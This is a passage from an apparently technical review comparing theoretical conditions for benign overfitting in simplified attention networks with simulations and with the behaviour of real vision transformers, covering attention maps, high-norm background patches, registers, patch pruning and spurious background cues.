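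Jiang and colleagues trained their single-layer network on many combinations of N, from 2 to 20, and SNR, from 0.16 to 15.6. Each image had 16 patches of 1,024 numbers, and all labels were correct. They stopped training at a loss of 0.01 and measured the test loss on 100 new images. The boundary between combinations with a test loss above 0.2 and those below it almost followed the curve N·SNR² = 1000. The theory supplies only the form of this curve, although they call it theoretically derived. The number 1,000 must come from the simulation, since the constant in the proof is about six million.

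Magen and colleagues made a similar heatmap for their network with one query vector. Their images had five patches of 900 numbers, and 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. They trained each network until it reproduced every training label, measured its accuracy on 2,000 new images, and averaged over five runs. The boundary in their heatmap lies near N·SNR² = 2.1, almost 500 times lower.

Most of this gap comes from the definition of the SNR. Jiang and colleagues' definition leaves out the one strong noise patch in each image, which in these simulations is 20 times as long as an ordinary noise patch. If the SNR is measured against the strong patch instead, it is 20 times smaller and N·SNR² is 400 times smaller, so the boundary moves from 1,000 to 2.5. Magen and colleagues' SNR needs no such correction, because all their noise patches are equally strong.

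The two runs in which Jiang and colleagues tracked the attention scores fit this explanation. N·SNR², measured against the strong patch, was 4.9 in the run where the signal gained attention and 1.1 in the run where the noise did. Both 2.1 and 2.5 fall between these values, although the two runs used four patches of 2,048 numbers.

The earlier comparison of weight lengths gives a similar threshold, N·SNR² = 2.2 for 10 per cent wrong labels. But that calculation applies to the max-margin solution, and training in the simulations stopped long before the networks could have reached it.

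The close match between 2.1 and 2.5 is probably partly luck. The simulations differ in the number of patches, the labels and the measure of success, and the strongest patch is not the only sensible yardstick. If we compare the signal with all the noise in an image, the boundaries are a factor of 4.6 apart:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Magen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patches per image | one with standard deviation 4, fourteen with 0.2 | four with standard deviation 1 |
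| Wrong labels | none | 10 per cent |
| Measure | test loss, with a cutoff of 0.2 | test accuracy |
| Boundary, SNR as each paper defines it | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| Boundary, relative to the strongest noise patch | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Boundary, relative to all noise patches together | 2.4 | 0.5 |

A simulation by Zhang and colleagues could help show whether only the strongest noise patch matters or all the noise does. They also used 16 patches of 1,024 numbers, with up to 22 training images and SNRs from 0.16 to 16, but gave all 15 noise patches the same strength. The constant that sets the boundary should be near 2.5 in the first case and near 36 in the second. They report a clear boundary of the predicted form but don't give the constant. They also trained the model against an attacker, which could shift the boundary.

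### How well do the heatmaps identify the exponent?

Agreement with a curve of constant N·SNR² is good evidence for the exponent 2 only if curves with other exponents would fit worse. The heatmap of Jiang and colleagues shows only a narrow range of their curve. At N = 2 the curve is at an SNR of 22, which is outside the plot. The visible part runs from about N = 4 to N = 20, so N changes by a factor of 5 and the SNR by a factor of 2.2.

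The table shows where the boundary would lie for three exponents if all three curves passed through N = 10 and an SNR of 10.

| N | SNR at the boundary, N·SNR² | N·SNR³ | N·SNR⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Between N = 5 and N = 20, the curves for exponents 2 and 3 differ by at most about 12 per cent in SNR. A clean boundary could still distinguish the two exponents, but neither Jiang and colleagues nor Magen and colleagues report a fitted exponent. An experiment with 1,000 images would be a much better test, because the predictions would differ by a factor of two.

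Another problem with very small training sets is that they may contain only one class. If labels are coin tosses, as in the data model, this happens in half of all training sets with two images, one in eight with four images, and about one in 500 with ten. The network then cannot learn the other class's signal, however strong it is. Its outputs for the missing class stay near zero, which alone gives an average test loss of at least about 0.35. So the left edge of such a heatmap shows high losses for a reason unrelated to noise memorisation. The theorem avoids this by requiring N to exceed a power of log d.

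An experiment with a fixed patch dimension d also cannot show whether the transition depends on d. For ReLU convolutional networks the relevant product is N·d·SNR⁴, which differs from N·SNR⁴ only by a constant factor when d is fixed. Fully distinguishing these conditions would require varying N, d and the signal length separately.

The simulated networks are also far smaller than the theorems require. The simulations therefore suggest that similar behaviour occurs well outside the range the theorems cover, but they don't verify the theorems within that range.

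The first heatmap could also arise without learned attention. If attention were frozen at equal weights, the boundary would have the same shape, and the formula given earlier puts it at an even lower value, about 400. The heatmap is evidence that the boundary depends on N·SNR², but it doesn't show that attention contributed to the result.

### Simulations of the separate predictions

Magen and colleagues tested more specific claims in a simulation. They trained a network on 200 two-patch images, with 40,000 numbers per patch and 5 per cent of the images mislabelled. As their theorem predicts, the network fitted only the correctly labelled images after one training step and all the training labels after two, and it still did well on new images. Attention also shifted as predicted.

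N·SNR² was 4.5 in this run, an eighth of the value the theorem requires for two patches. The dimension was 400 times too small, even ignoring constants and logarithms. With a smaller step size, the network took about 150 steps to reach the same state. Magen and colleagues report similar behaviour for multi-layer transformers and for training with weight decay.

Sakamoto and Sato, who keep the direction v fixed and train only attention, ran three simulations with N = 20, eight patches and 20 per cent wrong labels.

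| d | Signal length | N·SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 100% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 80% | 100% |

The three predicted outcomes appear in the predicted order. In the last row, the network fits exactly the 80 per cent of labels that are correct. In the first row, attention in wrongly labelled images sometimes settles on pure noise patches instead of the patch with a faint signal of the other class. But the constants don't match a literal reading of the theorem, which places benign overfitting where N·SNR² is close to zero. That value is 4 in the benign run and 0.1 in the harmful one. With 5,000 numbers per patch, the harmful run's SNR² is 0.005, below d^(−1/2) = 0.014, where Sakamoto and Sato expect harmful overfitting. Their heatmap, which varies d and the signal length, also supports their boundary.

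The adversarial simulations of Zhang and colleagues give some evidence that attention itself matters. Their attacker could move each patch by 5 per cent of the signal length, but a network that weights 16 patches equally can withstand only about 4.4 per cent for both classes. The region of high robust accuracy in their heatmap therefore suggests that attention had moved towards the signal.

They also measured attention directly, in runs with two patches, 25 images and an SNR of 16. With a budget of 2 per cent of the signal length, the entropy of the attention weights fell almost to zero, so one patch received nearly all the attention. At 10 per cent the entropy stayed high, but the network still fitted the training set, though more slowly and with a much larger value matrix. Both results match the theory. At 50 per cent the training loss did not fall. Zhang and colleagues relate this failure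 to their theorem on large budgets, but that theorem applies only to budgets of 100 per cent or more. The limit for equal attention, about 35 per cent for two patches, fits better.

### Real images with added noise

Testing the condition on real images requires knowing the lengths of the signal and noise vectors, but neither has an agreed definition in a photograph. The informative part looks different in every image, the background often carries information about the class, and one patch can contain both. Two groups therefore treated the original image as the signal and added noise of known strength.

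Jiang and colleagues used MNIST and added Gaussian noise to a border four pixels wide. The digits are mostly in the middle of the image, so the noise lies beside the signal, roughly as in the patch model. They then multiplied the original image and the noise by different factors and took the ratio of these factors as the SNR. Factors of 1/6 and 5/6 give an SNR of 0.2, and factors of 2/3 and 1/3 give an SNR of 2. The theorem instead uses a ratio of lengths, though the two ratios should be proportional within one data set.

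Jiang and colleagues used a network with two attention layers of four heads each, followed by a small ReLU network. They varied N from 3,000 to 8,400 and the SNR from 0.2 to 2.0, and the test loss fell as either increased. They describe this as a transition between harmful and benign overfitting, but they don't compare it with a curve of constant N·SNR². That comparison would be hard to make with these data because SNR² changes by a factor of 100 and N by a factor of only 2.8, so nearly all the variation in N·SNR² comes from the added noise.

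Zhang and colleagues used more data sets. They rescaled every image to the same length and added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel, so the noise also covered the object. They trained the networks against an attacker and measured accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

| Data set | Training images | SNR | Accuracy cutoff in the two-colour heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 to 6,000 | 0.4 to 2 | 93% |
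| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.4 to 10 | 65% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100 to 1,000 | 0.4 to 10 | 70% |

Accuracy rose with N and with the SNR on all three data sets, and Zhang and colleagues report a clear phase transition. The two-colour heatmaps are weak evidence for that, because a cutoff makes even a gradual improvement look like a sharp edge, and the cutoff differs between data sets. The full Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so 100 images could not include one of each. An accuracy of 70 per cent from so few images suggests that the experiment used fewer classes or a pretrained network.

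Another difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues count the entire original image as signal, including grass, sky and anything else unrelated to the class. At a stated SNR of 10, the added noise is faint, but the unrelated content is unchanged. The SNR that matters for learning could therefore be much lower than the stated one, and it would stop improving once the added noise became negligible.

More images and less noise help almost any classifier, so this pattern alone is weak evidence for any particular theory. The more specific prediction is that ten times as many images should offset an SNR about 3.2 times lower. The CIFAR-10 experiment covers a wide enough range to test this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

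### Pretrained networks

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ViT-Base, pretrained on a large collection of images. They froze everything except the query, key and value matrices of the last attention layer, so the earlier layers converted pixels into patch vectors the same way throughout training. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, clean and robust accuracy again rose with N and the SNR.

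The authors conclude that their theory extends to realistic architectures. However, they controlled the SNR in the pixels, while the layer they trained receives the output of earlier layers. Those layers may suppress pixel noise, and their attention mixes information between patches. The SNR at the trained layer is therefore unknown and may not be proportional to the SNR on the heatmap's axis.

Sakamoto and Sato took a pretrained vision transformer and the language model BERT, reset the last attention layer of each and trained only that layer, with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. They added no noise to the inputs. They say they could not control the SNR, because it depends on the data set and the pretrained model, so they varied N instead. Their theorem predicts that, for a fixed SNR, a network fits the wrong labels when N is small but not when N is large. The table shows averages over three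 runs. AG-news is a set of news texts sorted by topic.

| Data set | | N = 20 | N = 200 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | training loss | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| | test accuracy | 88.5% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | training loss | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| | test accuracy | 95.9% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| AG-news | training loss | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | test accuracy | 83.6% | 82.2% | 77.6% |

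On CIFAR-10 the training loss rises with N, as predicted, but the network never reaches the point of ignoring the wrong labels. If it could not tell wrongly labelled images from the others, the lowest possible training loss with 10 per cent wrong labels would be about 0.33, and higher still if the wrong labels were spread over several classes. The loss was 0.12 even with 1,000 images, so the network had memorised many of the wrong labels. On MNIST it memorised nearly all of them and test accuracy still improved, which Sakamoto and Sato reasonably regard as closer to benign than to harmful overfitting.

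On AG-news, the network fits all the training labels, but its test accuracy falls by six percentage points as N grows from 20 to 1,000. Sakamoto and Sato suggest harmful overfitting. But if the SNR is fixed, N·SNR² grows with N, so more data should not reduce accuracy. Memorised examples may be interfering with one another. Models of this kind typically use 768 numbers per patch or word, which is far too few for the noise in 1,000 examples to be nearly orthogonal in the sense that the theorems need.

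A classifier trained on N = 20 photographs, two of each of ten kinds of object, could not get 96 per cent right unless the frozen parts of the network already separated the classes. That matches Sakamoto and Sato's assumption of a fixed, well-chosen v, but it means these experiments can't test the conditions of Jiang and colleagues or Magen and colleagues, in which the network must learn the signal's direction from the same N examples.

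### Controlling the share of relevant patches

*Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (Brothers, 2025) controls the number of relevant patches rather than their strength. It defines the SNR as the fraction of input vectors that matter for the task. In the patch model with 16 patches, this fraction is always 1/16, however strong the signal is, so results for this SNR don't carry over to the one based on signal strength.

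The study compares ways of combining a transformer's output vectors into one. Average pooling weights them equally, max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate, and a class token collects information during the earlier layers. Adaptive pooling computes a query from one of the outputs and uses it to assign softmax weights to all of them.

In the main test, each input consisted of 128 vectors of 16 numbers, with one vector marked as the target. The network had to predict the average position of the k vectors nearest to the target. By varying k from 1 to 128, Brothers controlled exactly what fraction of the vectors mattered. Adaptive pooling had the lowest error overall, and for fractions between 0.03 and 0.25 its error was about a tenth of any other method's. Average pooling did best when at least half of the vectors mattered and got worse as the fraction fell. The class token did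 slightly worse than average pooling throughout.

This supports the view that a softmax can keep irrelevant patches out of the result where equal weighting can't. It doesn't test the N·SNR² condition, because the data set contained a million examples and the networks could hardly succeed by memorising. The task also marks the target, and adaptive pooling takes its query from there, so the model is given a relevant query vector and doesn't have to find one.

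Brothers then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with each image cut into 64 patches.

| Pooling method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| Average | 87.2% | 59.6% |
| Max | 87.7% | 60.6% |
| Adaptive, query from the central patches | 88.0% | 61.2% |
| Adaptive, query from a corner patch | 87.0% | 57.1% |

A query from the centre works better than one from the corner, as expected if the object is usually in the middle. In the artificial task, max pooling beat average pooling only when fewer than about a tenth of the vectors were relevant. Max pooling also does better on CIFAR, so Brothers tentatively concludes that the natural SNR is low there, with perhaps only a few of the 64 patches carrying most of the useful information.

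This inference is weak because the two methods differ by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, and max pooling could have an advantage on photographs for other reasons. Even if the estimate of the number of informative patches is right, calculating N·SNR² also requires the length of the signal relative to the noise.

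## Does the theory match how real vision transformers behave?

The theory matches real vision transformers only in part. The patch model predicts that a network mostly doesn't need background patches, and that it will learn a background that correlates with the label as readily as the object. Vision transformers trained on photographs behave roughly that way. But the model doesn't explain why early vision transformers needed so many more images than convolutional networks, or why large ones store information about the whole image in blank patches of sky or wall. Experiments also rarely measure the quantities in the theorems.

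### How much data vision transformers need

In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers were less accurate than convolutional networks when pretrained on about a million images, but more accurate when pretrained on hundreds of millions. They pretrained the networks on three collections of labelled images, then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) and measured its accuracy there.

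| Pretraining images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT, 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, and transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. A second experiment used random subsets of JFT, Google's internal image dataset. ViT-B/32 did much worse than ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar speed, with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

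Better training has since closed most of this gap on ImageNet. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) recounts how DeiT, a modified vision transformer, avoided huge pretraining sets by learning partly from the outputs of a trained convolutional network. Newer training methods improved convolutional networks too. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) compare recent networks on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels in *ViT-5*. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, DeiT-III is a plain vision transformer with a newer training recipe, and ViT-5 also updates the transformer's components.

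| Size | ConvNeXt | DeiT-III | ViT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 82.1% | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Base | 83.8% | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| Large | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.9% |

The base-size DeiT-III reaches 85.0 per cent accuracy at 384 × 384 pixels, the resolution that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Their original network of that size reached 77.9 per cent with the same 1.3 million images and 84.2 per cent with JFT. The newer training recipe therefore raised accuracy more than using 230 times as many images did.

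*Dynamic self-ensemble on multi-exit residual vision transformer for small-data image classification* (2026) reports that a plain ViT-B trails transformers with built-in convolutions on small data sets of 32 × 32 pixel images. Cutting each image into 64 patches instead of 4 did not close the gap, although it increased computation almost thirteenfold.

### Why the theorem points the other way

Jiang and colleagues conclude from their theorem that vision transformers need fewer images than convolutional networks when the SNR is at most 1. Experience with real networks seems to show the opposite, but the two comparisons are of different quantities. The theorem concerns how many images networks need to reach a small test loss when they fit their training data almost perfectly. In the JFT experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the best validation accuracy from each training run, so the networks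 need not have fitted their training data that closely.

The exponents in the theorems allow the pattern that Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw. Suppose a transformer needs 100/SNR² images and a convolutional network needs 10/SNR³. Both then need 10,000 images when the SNR is 0.1. With fewer images, the convolutional network can learn weaker signals than the transformer can, and with more images, the transformer can learn weaker ones. These constants are invented, though, and one would also expect a crossover whenever a flexible network has to learn what a more specialised one has built in.

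The transformer's advantage also depends on which network it is compared with. The theorem compares it with the network of Cao and colleagues, which does not use plain ReLU, the activation in standard convolutional networks like ResNet. In the earlier comparison at an SNR of 0.1, the transformer needed 100 images and the network of Cao and colleagues needed 1,000 (for q = 3). At the same SNR, with d = 768 and all constants again set to 1, the ReLU network of Kou and colleagues needs only 13.

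The last figure is for test error rather than test loss, so the ranking is only approximate. But the transformer's apparent advantage disappears when it is compared with a more realistic baseline.

The usual explanation for the early data gap is that convolutional networks have useful assumptions built in. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) names locality (the lower layers process only small neighbourhoods) and weight sharing (the same filter applies everywhere). Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations between patches from data.

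Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, prove how much these two assumptions can save. Their images have M patches of d numbers. One patch, at a random position, contains a signal vector multiplied by the label, and Gaussian noise covers every patch. They compare a convolutional network with a locally connected one, which has a separate filter for each patch, and a fully connected one, which isn't told where the patches are. They state their results in terms of the noise variance. Converted to the SNR, with constants and logarithms left out, these become:

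| Network | Locality | Weight sharing | N·SNR² | Value for M = 196, d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | yes | yes | 1 + M/d is enough | 1.3 |
| Locally connected | yes | no | at least M | 196 |
| Fully connected | no | no | at least M² | 38,416 |

If d is at least of order M, the convolutional network again needs N·SNR² to exceed a constant, so it can match the transformer's exponent on data of this kind. Lahoti and colleagues, who don't analyse attention, give the network an activation function that sets small filter outputs to zero. This removes much of the noise, as attention does in the transformer.

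The table also suggests why the patch model can't reproduce the early data gap. The simplified transformer starts with both assumptions built in, because its images are already cut into the right patches and it applies the same three matrices to each one. Its signal also always fills exactly one patch, whereas an object in a photograph usually covers many, and moving the object by a few pixels changes the numbers in all of them. A convolutional network copes well with such shifts because its filters slide across the image in small steps, but the patch model doesn't include them.

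The theorem is consistent with the early experiments, but it doesn't explain the gap or its disappearance. Better training removed most of the gap on ImageNet with nearly the same architecture, so the early results are weaker evidence about attention itself than people first thought.

### Where attention goes

In the patch model, when N·SNR² is large, nearly all the attention in a training image ends up on the signal patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues traced attention in a trained ViT-L/16 from the output back to the pixels by averaging the heads in each layer and multiplying the results across layers. The maps highlight regions that matter for the class, such as the animal in an animal picture. This agrees with the prediction, but the maps are only examples and don't measure how much of the attention falls on the object.

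Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, measured how the class token divides its attention between objects and background in DINOv2-L, a large vision transformer trained without labels. They used 100 photographs with marked object outlines. In the last layer, the class token gave 42 per cent of its attention to patches containing any part of an object and 51 per cent to background patches. More than half of the background's share went to what they call rogue patches, background patches that each receive more attention than any object patch in the image.

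This share is nearly the same quantity as the attention weight in the theorems, and it is far from 1. The comparison is imperfect because the theorems that predict a share near 1 concern training images with one signal patch. DINOv2 also never learned from class labels, so nothing in its training marked the outlined object as the signal.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, had found that the odd background patches are a widespread phenomenon. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2 per cent of patches leave the network as vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. They sit mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. To find out what these vectors contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single patches:

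| What the classifier predicts | Accuracy from an ordinary patch | Accuracy from a high-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's own position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The network seems to discard what these patches show and reuse them to store information about the whole image.

Attention to such patches only looks like the harmful case of the patch model, where attention settles on noise. A memorised noise patch helps to classify only the training image it came from, whereas these vectors help to classify new images. By the last layer, the vector for a patch of empty sky may carry plenty of information about the aeroplane, which makes it a signal patch in the model's terms. The model has only one layer, where a patch's vector describes what is visible in that patch. In a deep network, the vector can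 describe other parts of the image instead, and a map of last-layer attention can then neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated Darcet and colleagues' study with more models and confirmed much of it. But they found high-norm patches, which have unusually long vectors, in small models too, whereas Darcet and colleagues had seen them only in the three largest DINOv2 sizes. In DINOv2-L, some patches drew a great deal of attention without having a high norm. High norm and high attention are therefore separate symptoms, although researchers often treat them as one.

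### How background patches acquire information about the whole image

Darcet and colleagues solved the problem by adding registers, a few extra trainable vectors that enter the network alongside the patches and are discarded at the end. Training DINOv2 with registers eliminated the high-norm patches. A method that finds objects from the patch vectors succeeded on 55.4 per cent of images in one data set, up from 35.3, while ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent.

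*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) later traced the high norms in an OpenCLIP model, which learned from images with captions, to fewer than ten neurons in one feedforward network. Copying the activity of such neurons to another patch moves the high-norm vector there. Moving it to an extra blank vector outside the image has much the same effect as a trained register, without any retraining. The OpenCLIP model needs these vectors somewhere, since setting the neurons to zero lowered its ImageNet accuracy by about 20 per cent.

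Ma and colleagues found an earlier cause in the patches' attention to the class token. In DINOv2-L, the patches that later become rogue start to attend unusually strongly to the class token around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rise sharply from about layer 17, and the class token begins to attend disproportionately to them around layers 18 to 20. When Ma and colleagues blocked patches from attending to the class token, the average norm of the rogue patches fell from 523 to 124, and their share of the class token's attention fell from 29 to 12 per cent. The share going to ordinary background rose from 22 to 30 per cent, while the object's rose only from 42 to 45 per cent. Even after the block, the rogue patches had more than twice the norm of other patches, so something else must contribute.

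Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, blame the training task. A label describes the whole image, and nothing in training requires the information about an object to stay in the patches that show it. Because attention connects all patches, the information can spread into the background patches, which are more numerous. They call this lazy aggregation. They tested for it by checking whether the patch whose output vector is most similar to the class token lies inside a box drawn around the object. It did in 43 per cent of images for a vision transformer and 68 per cent for a ResNet, where the average over all positions served as the class token. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer raised its score on this test from 50 to 60 per cent but lowered its accuracy from 72 to 64 per cent. Registers removed the high norms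 without improving the score.

Not all of these explanations fit every model. In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) found high-norm patches in SigLIP 2, an image model with no class token, so reading from the class token can't be the cause there. The account of Shi and colleagues is more general, but less specific about which patches will change and when.

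The patch model can't distinguish between these accounts, because its transformer lacks the class token, feedforward networks and deeper layers that the accounts involve. This transformer can't move information into a background patch and read it later.

### Dropping patches

The patch model predicts that removing noise patches from a new image helps. In the earlier example of a new image with 16 patches, the network's output was 0.53. Removing eight of the 15 noise patches raises it to about 1.05, because less noise dilutes the signal.

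Shi and colleagues ran a comparable test on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They ranked patches by the similarity of their output vectors to the class token, then masked patches in the input image and ran the network again. The highest-ranked patches were mostly background. Masking more than half of all patches, starting with the highest-ranked, did not reduce accuracy, and raised it by as much as 1.2 percentage points. Masking the lowest-ranked patches first, which are more often part of the object, cut accuracy by up to 60 per cent. The direction of these effects agrees with the patch model, though the test measured accuracy rather than the size of the output.

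The result also complicates Shi and colleagues' claim that the network uses background as evidence. If removing the background pixels does no harm, the evidence must come from the object, and the background patches only store it.

Wyatt and colleagues removed patches at several depths inside the network and checked whether it still predicted the same class. Their main model was DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with a linear ImageNet classifier on top. They first estimated each patch's influence by deleting a thousand random sets of patches per image. Keeping only the most influential quarter of the patches preserved about 98.2 per cent of the predictions, and keeping half preserved 98.9 per cent. These figures are close to a best case, because the patches were ranked using experiments on the same image and the same prediction.

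Neither study ranked patches by attention, but attention-based methods support the same conclusion about which patches are dispensable. *Patch Pruning Strategy Based on Robust Statistical Measures of Attention Weight Diversity* (2025) ranks patches by how much the attention heads differ over them. When the method keeps 70 per cent of patches, it discards mostly background, and when it keeps 40 per cent, it still retains the object.

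*Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (2026) instead measures how widely each patch spreads its own attention. Patches on the object tend to concentrate their attention on a few others, while background patches spread it more widely. The patch model predicts this difference for new images, because training makes the signal query favour the signal key, while the query of an unfamiliar noise patch has no systematic preference. The theory and the measurement concern nearly the same quantity here, although the measured pattern also varies with depth.

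The high-norm patches are the exception. Wyatt and colleagues kept a random block of about a tenth of the patches from the middle of the network onwards and counted how often the prediction survived:

| Network and treatment | Predictions that survive |
|---|---|
| DINOv3, class token and registers kept | 49% |
| DINOv3, class token and registers removed | 4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 9% |
| SigLIP 2, five random patches also kept | 12% |
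| SigLIP 2, five highest-norm patches also kept | 37% |

Five of SigLIP 2's 441 patches make a large difference, and they tend to lie in the background. In the patch model, by contrast, a patch that shows nothing relevant is never worth keeping.

### Misleading backgrounds

The patch model calls a patch a signal because it predicts the label, whether or not it shows the object. A bird feeder that often appears with hummingbirds is therefore partly signal. Suppose a background vector β appears in a fraction r₊ of the images of class +1 and a fraction r₋ of those of class −1. At equal attention, early in training, its inner product with v grows by

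η‖β‖²(r₊ − r₋)/(4M)

per step, by the same calculation that gives η‖μ‖²/(4M) for the signal. If the feeder appears in half of the images of one class and a tenth of the other, and its vector is twice as long as the object's, it grows 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 times as fast. Attention then starts to favour the feeder in the images that contain it.

More training images of the same kind don't fix this, because the feeder's growth rate relative to that of an ordinary noise patch rises in proportion to N, just as the object's does. Under the theorems the result still counts as success, because the test images come from the same source and the feeder still predicts their class; the network fails only when the setting changes.

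Trained vision transformers do rely on cues that aren't part of the object. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search for such cues, which found bird feeders for the class "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car" in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) locates the features inside a vision transformer that correspond to such cues, and switches them off to reduce the bias. It does this for the same two classes and five others, with cues that include eucalyptus for koalas and a tennis court or player for rackets.

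Reliance on context varies, however. Wyatt and colleagues measured how much of the patches' influence on correct predictions lies outside the box around the object. A score of 1 means the influence is spread evenly over the image. Seven of their eight models scored between 0.29 and 0.38, and SigLIP 2 scored about 0.9. If the box covers half the image, a score of 0.3 means that about 15 per cent of the influence lies outside it. So on average most of these models rely mainly on the object, even if the feeder matters a good deal for hummingbirds.

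*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the training procedure can substantially change how much a network relies on cues outside the object, even when the architecture stays the same. Its measure of this reliance uses boxes or outlines around objects and has no independent list of misleading cues to check against.

These findings are consistent with the patch model but don't test its formula. Testing it would require measuring how often a cue appears in each class and how strong it is relative to the object. The findings also don't show that attention is responsible, since a linear classifier trained on the same patches would learn to use the feeder as a cue for the same reason.

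### Why study such a simple model?

Most theories of image classification would predict that backgrounds are largely dispensable and that networks exploit cues that correlate with the label, so it is easy for a theory to match the direction of these results. A quantitative test would compare the predicted and measured changes in the result when N or the signal strength changes by a known factor. The JFT experiment comes closest, because N rises from 9 million to 303 million images from the same source. According to the theorems, this should let a transformer learn signals about 5.8 times weaker, and a convolutional network with q = 3 signals about 3.2 times weaker. But the experiment measures average accuracy over photographs whose SNR is unknown, so it can't test either number.

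Theorists still have good reasons to keep the model simple. Lahoti and colleagues explain that one can't prove a convolutional network superior to a fully connected one without specifying the training algorithm, because an unrestricted algorithm could make the fully connected network imitate the convolutional one. Proving that a network fails requires following a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data, which isn't feasible with photographs. Jiang and colleagues say they simplified the transformer to concentrate on attention, which they regard as its most critical part. A simple model also lets theorists change one component at a time. The transformer and ResNet that Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared differed in many ways, but in the patch model a theorist can replace a single activation function and see the exponent change.

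Ma and colleagues show how such a model can be useful for real networks. They analyse a transformer reduced to attention and residual connections, in which the class token's vector keeps a fixed direction. If every patch gives the class token at least 10 per cent of its attention in each layer, the relative distance between patches and class token shrinks by at least 5 per cent per layer, so less than 30 per cent of it remains after 24 layers. As they acknowledge, this analysis does not explain which patches become rogue or why their norms grow. But it identifies a connection that can be cut in a trained network, and cutting it removed most of the rogue patches' excess norm.
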